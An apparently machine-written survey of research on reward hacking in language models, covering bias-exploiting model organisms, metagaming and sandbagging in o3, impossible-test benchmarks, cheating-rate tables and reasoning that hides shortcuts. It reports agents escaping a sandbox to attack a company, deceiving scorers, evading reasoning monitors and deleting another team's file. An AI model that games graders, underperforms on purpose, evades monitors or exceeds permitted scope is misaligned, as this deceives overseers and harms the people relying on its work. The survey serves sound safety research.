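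This took both knowledge of the biases and practice at exploiting them. After reading the documents but before the later training, the model exploited the biases about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models that went through only the later training showed much less of the behavior. The result also held for two other sets of five held-out biases.

The documents attributed the biases to the same fictional Oxford study, so the model may have learned only to do whatever that study listed. To test this, Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary blocks of code. They asked the model about a different article and checked whether its answer catered to the new bias. For comparison, they used articles that attributed biases to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers.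 Before the model was trained to exploit biases, it made almost no difference whose bias the article described. Afterward, the model catered more to the reward models' biases than to the others'.

This transfer distinguishes a general model of the grader from a collection of habits. If a language model has learned to write "Certainly" because the word earns points, there is no reason to expect it to start adding code blocks after reading a news article.

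The experiment shows that such transfer is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it. Marks and colleagues gave the model a written list of its grader's faults and rewarded it for exploiting nearly all of them. In ordinary training, a model would have to infer the faults from its scores or from what it had read about similar graders, and it would earn many of its rewards through good work.

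Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used a simpler method that trains a model to prefer high-scoring responses over low-scoring ones. Their model also exploited held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses generalized less well, so the contrast between rewarded and unrewarded behavior may help a model learn what the rewarded responses have in common.

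They also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited quite different biases, such as when it recommended a film or quoted a country's population for no reason. The same pattern appeared when the model read the documents about reward models. This suggests that the model had connected the behaviors with each other and with the idea of a biased reward model. But the pattern also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama, so it isn't a reliable sign of reward-seeking.

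Marks and colleagues had also trained their model to hide what it was doing, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to its training data and found the documents about reward-model biases. One needed only 90 minutes. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. That team noticed odd behavior but couldn't rule out that training had taught each oddity separately. Access to the data may have made the other teams' task unrealistically easy, since real training data might not contain a written explanation of the model's motive.

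### Learning to hack from correct solutions

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that a model can learn to hack even from examples that contain no hacks, so no longer rewarding hacks may not be enough to prevent them. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that included an incorrect test, along with a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. A hack here is a program that makes a special exception for the incorrect test.

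They sampled ten solutions per problem and discarded the hacks, which left 146 honest solutions and the reasoning behind them. They then trained models to reproduce both, but without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. This could make a model hack more often than before, even on problems of the same kind.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the training samples. Half of the samples mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. The model that wrote them still solved the problem properly, but models trained on them learned to think about the tests unprompted and didn't always choose the honest solution.

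A language-model judge had identified the hacks and might have missed some. With only 146 samples, Azarbal and colleagues could check many by hand, and they removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

The result depended on how much a model hacked before training. Training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions made GPT-4o hack more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. For a model that already thinks about exploiting the tests, the honest endings may matter more than the reasoning before them. Every model still hacked more than one trained with the original prompt left in place. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained with the prompt may learn to link the reasoning to the prompt.

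Training on the solutions without the reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributes, but Azarbal and colleagues hadn't tried this when they published. They also didn't change the models' beliefs about a grader, so the experiment measures hacking but can't show whether the models had become reward-seeking.

The training here was imitation, which reinforces every piece of reasoning in the examples. Reinforcement learning with a perfect grader would reinforce reasoning about tests only if it led to correct solutions more often than other reasoning did. Suppose 8 of a model's 16 attempts at a problem consider the tests, and 6 of those are correct, while 4 of the other 8 are correct. Under GRPO, the attempts that consider the tests get an average advantage of +0.26, and the others get −0.26. Every score is accurate, but training makes the model think about the tests more often. If it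 is later given a faulty test, it will be more likely to notice that it could pass by cheating.

Azarbal has since worked on reversing the procedure. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on those answers under a more permissive prompt. The aim is for the model to behave well even when its instructions don't rule out cheating.

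## Observations of frontier models in training, testing and use

Accurate grading can teach a model to think about its tests if such thinking helps it pass them honestly. This may have happened on a large scale when OpenAI trained o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed o3's written reasoning through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about how its work would be graded and monitored, yet the researchers observed very little successful reward hacking in its training environments.

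### More thought about graders, but little hacking

Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a language-model monitor to find metagaming in o3's reasoning. Metagaming became more common both in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in hard engineering tasks that test capability. In an impossible coding task, for example, o3's reasoning included speculation about whether hidden tests would reveal how it had got around the requirements.

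A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model suspects that it is in an alignment evaluation, rose from 2% to 20.6% in those evaluations but stayed at zero in the engineering tasks, so o3 wasn't simply becoming suspicious of everything. The increase in metagaming wasn't just a result of longer reasoning either, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

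How much o3 reasoned about being evaluated also depended on its incentives. In one version of an evaluation, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. This reasoning increased during training in that version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold blocked deployment.

One explanation for the growth in reasoning about the grader is that predicting what the grader checks helps mainly by revealing legitimate requirements. Models that do this well would therefore keep an advantage even if graders never made mistakes. Suppose thinking about hidden tests turns a failure into an honest success in 5% of attempts, while 0.1% of attempts succeed by hacking. A training step with 512 attempts would then contain about 26 of these honest successes and an average of 0.5 successful hacks, so training would strengthen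 reasoning about the grader almost entirely by rewarding honest work.

The other explanation is that o3 was becoming more disposed to pursue reward before it had many errors to exploit. The growing grader gap in Højmark and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation, as do variations on the test in which o3 gave an even number when asked for an odd one. The late checkpoint followed the hint about the grader's preference more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3. It sometimes did so even after the researchers told it that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did.

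These explanations are compatible. Legitimate requirements could have trained o3 to predict what the grader rewards, and o3 could then have done the same when the grader rewarded something bad. The low hacking rate is therefore better evidence about the training environments than about what o3 would do in others. It also includes only successful hacks that the researchers noticed, so it leaves out failed attempts and errors that fooled both the grader and the researchers.

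### How much of this reaches users

Safety training reduced metagaming in some tests but not in others. In the impossible coding task, the metagaming rate was 62.1% at the end of the capabilities training studied and 58.3% in the released o3. In the test where high scores block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can get through safety training by slightly adjusting its idea of what the grader rewards, which may be easier than adopting the aims its developers want it to have.

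Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures aren't comparable, because one counts whole conversations and the other single replies, and they come from different models. Both are probably undercounts, since reviewers only looked at what an automatic filter had flagged.

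The evaluations were designed to make oversight relevant, whereas a request for a recipe gives the model little reason to consider it. According to Schoen, even the late o3 checkpoint hardly mentioned oversight in simple coding tasks and short chats. When fixing bugs in a larger codebase, it often reasoned at length about what a grader might check.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from users' public posts. A language model labeled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents hack. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can only report hacks they notice.

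### Fixed habits or flexible pursuit of reward

An essay posted online in 2026 starts with a puzzle about GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, couldn't give it a meaningful score on a set of software tasks because it cheated so often. Yet the essay reports that its author used the model nearly every day and almost never saw it cheat. The model would be close to useless if it treated every request as a test to beat.

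"When Predicting What Evaluators Reward Is Mostly Predicting What They Want" distinguishes fixed habits left by training from flexible pursuit of reward, which changes with the evidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has stock phrases that annoy many users. It can explain why a phrase doesn't work on a particular user, then use the phrase again. A policy that was trying to please the user, or to make a judge think it had, would adapt. The paper suggests that language-model judges may have rewarded such phrases almost everywhere in training, so the model never had to learn when they would work.

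The cheating that alarmed people in 2026 looks much more flexible. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also exchanged messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer. An agent following a fixed habit wouldn't get past so many unfamiliar obstacles.

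The author proposes that models pursue reward where they perceive grading and behave differently elsewhere. A task with a clear goal, a closed environment and a score looks like training, while a rambling question about software design doesn't. At home, the author found that a model exploited flaws in the scoring when a program scored each attempt. When the author gave it the same criteria as background reading, its work was much closer to what the author wanted. This is one person's informal experience, but anyone with a suitable task could test it.

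Schoen disagreed, arguing that the evidence increasingly shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants, and citing the experiments that changed o3's beliefs. The author had already accepted those results, so the two mostly disagree about how far the behavior extends. Schoen gave less weight to the author's good experiences because other people see models hack fairly regularly in everyday coding. The author found that plausible and replied that the essay had claimed only that the behavior depends on context.

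They also differed over what counts as ungraded work. The author was impressed that Sol had become good at software design, which is hard to grade, without its cheating carrying over. Schoen answered that companies routinely have models grade such work against rubrics written by other models. If so, Sol's good behavior in design discussions may be a product of graded training.

One commenter extended this idea, suggesting that a model that can guess exactly what the grader checks may do everything it can to satisfy those checks. But if the grader applies a complicated mix of criteria to realistic requests, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user reasonably wants. In the earlier equation, much of b, the grader's predictable error, becomes noise when the grader is hard to guess. An evaluator-model policy would then behave like an intent-following one without having changed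 its aim. It would still exploit any bias it could predict, such as a general preference for confident answers.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that care about performing well in training and evaluation. On work that is hard to check, such a model would guess how someone might check it and try to do well across those possibilities. Better reward signals could redirect the model quickly, because it would mainly have to update its beliefs about what earns reward. The danger is that it would put no effort into anything it thought nobody could check. This describes many parts of safety research, so the model's work on them could look thorough and still be wrong.

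The essay also criticizes the concept of metagaming. Suppose two people write the same coding task. One expects the model to consider how they will grade the result, and the other regards grading as outside the task. Because the text is identical, the model can't work out which person wrote it without considering things that may lie outside the task. Schoen agreed that the concept is loose but pointed to clearer cases, such as a model deciding not to cheat because an unmentioned monitor might be watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had written that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

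The contrast between tests and everyday use may have explanations other than perceived grading. Another reader suggested that the important difference is how long a model works without anyone checking on it. Test tasks are often long and unsupervised, while most users check the work frequently. Difficulty may matter too, since a model has more to gain from cheating when it can't succeed honestly. Researchers could separate these factors by giving a model the same tasks with and without a visible score, and varying the difficulty and the amount of supervision.

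### Tests in which the score and the instructions conflict

Most coding benchmarks can't distinguish a model that follows the instructions from one that follows the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by changing the tests. One of its tasks asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. For one range the right answer is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The model has instructions to put the written specification first, so any program that passes violates them, and a model that follows the intent of the task should score zero.

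The benchmark has two versions. One changes a single expected answer, and the other keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it. Zhong and colleagues applied both to short programming problems and to repairs of real software. With one answer changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the short problems. With contradictory tests, it cheated on 54% of the repairs, perhaps because a contradiction is easier to recognize as a mistake.

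Those figures come from the strictest instructions the team tried, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test. On the short problems with contradictory tests, looser wording raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 1% to 92%. OpenAI's o3 cheated on 33% of these problems with the strict wording and more than 85% with the looser wording. One of the looser prompts asked for a program that met the specification and told the model not to modify the tests, but didn't ask it to pass them.

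Wording made less difference to the repairs, where GPT-5's rate was 66% with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones. Letting models flag the problem for a person and stop helped much more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Many of GPT-5's and o3's cheats therefore happened only because the models had no approved alternative to passing. This could mean that the models prefer to be honest when they can, or that they seek reward and conclude that anyone who offers such an alternative will reward them for using it.

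More recent rates come from the security company Gray Swan. The reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 it ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
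| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes the rate for the lowest-scoring Claude and nearly reaches the rate for Gemini 4 Neon. The highest and lowest rates are too far apart for chance to explain. Google's models span most of the range, so a high rate isn't an unavoidable result of training capable agents.

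Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a grader's error. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have been trying to pass a check on free space, or it may have been careless.

### What a cheating rate measures

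A model's cheating rate depends on both its disposition and how obvious the conflict between the tests and the instructions is. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark leave it unclear which takes priority. A model that obeys clear instructions but follows the tests when in doubt would cheat on 50% of tasks. So would a model that ignores all instructions but finds a way to cheat only half the time. The first model needs clearer instructions, while the second would become more dangerous as its skills improved.

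NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. This is sensible for deciding whether a benchmark score is valid, because an accidental shortcut inflates the score as much as a deliberate one, but it makes the resulting cheating rate a poor measure of motive.

Comparing cheating rates as the rule becomes more explicit gives some idea of how much cheating comes from misunderstanding. Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no rule against cheating to 8.5% with a detailed list of prohibited behavior and a warning that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt, and four cheated more than before. The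 models also shifted from searching for published solutions toward looking for answers in the test system itself.

We can't tell from that drop how much of the original cheating was innocent, because the warning both clarified what the evaluator wanted and changed what would earn a passing grade. An intent-following policy should stop cheating because of the clarification, and an evaluator-model policy should stop because of the change in grading. A better test would state the rule clearly and vary only the model's belief about whether cheating will earn reward.

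Some models break rules they have plainly understood. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. All five models in its cybersecurity study cheated. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. Unclear instructions can't explain these cases. AISI regards its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some cheating.

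Cues about what others have done can matter more than rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Some of this effect carried over to a new problem where the agents saw no earlier submissions. Among those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

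In Vaid's experiments, nearly all agents copied a cheat labeled as accepted, and most also copied one labeled as rejected. The difference shows that the agents were partly responding to the grader's verdict. But a policy that understood the grader and cared only about its score should have avoided a method that had just failed. Imitation seems to explain part of the behavior, so the cheating rate doesn't measure reward-seeking alone, even when it is higher for accepted cheats.

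*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) places detectable loopholes in computer tasks so that researchers can verify whether a model cheated. It also varies how much the prompt reveals about the loopholes, so researchers can test whether a warning prevents only the hacks it describes or also ones its writer didn't anticipate. A model with a general grasp of what users want should avoid both.

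### Why written reasoning is a poor gauge

Relying on a model's reasoning to tell misunderstanding from pursuit of reward is risky. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

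The accident makes some apparent successes harder to interpret. In OpenAI's record-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% in the late o3 checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model's behavior did change in that test, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

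A model's reasoning can be hard to interpret even when the model isn't hiding anything. As training progressed, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight and feedback from outside the task. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review, and a search for the word "grader" would have missed it. The reasoning was also so long and repetitive that a reader could often find support for several different motives. Schoen thinks the reasoning couldn't show whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

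Newer models may be more aware of evaluation than o3 was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading during training in rare cases.

GPT-6.2 Astra also has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. It may be much less inclined to cheat, or better at recognizing when someone will look for cheating. There is no direct evidence that such awareness lowered its rate on those tests. But in earlier OpenAI experiments, o3's awareness of alignment evaluations affected how often it misbehaved, so the second explanation is reasonable.

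Evaluators can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by replaying requests from real users. But few of these requests involve a conflict between what scores well and what the user wants. If one conversation in 1,000 contained such a conflict, evaluators would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one, and many more to estimate how often the model chooses the higher score over the user's wishes.
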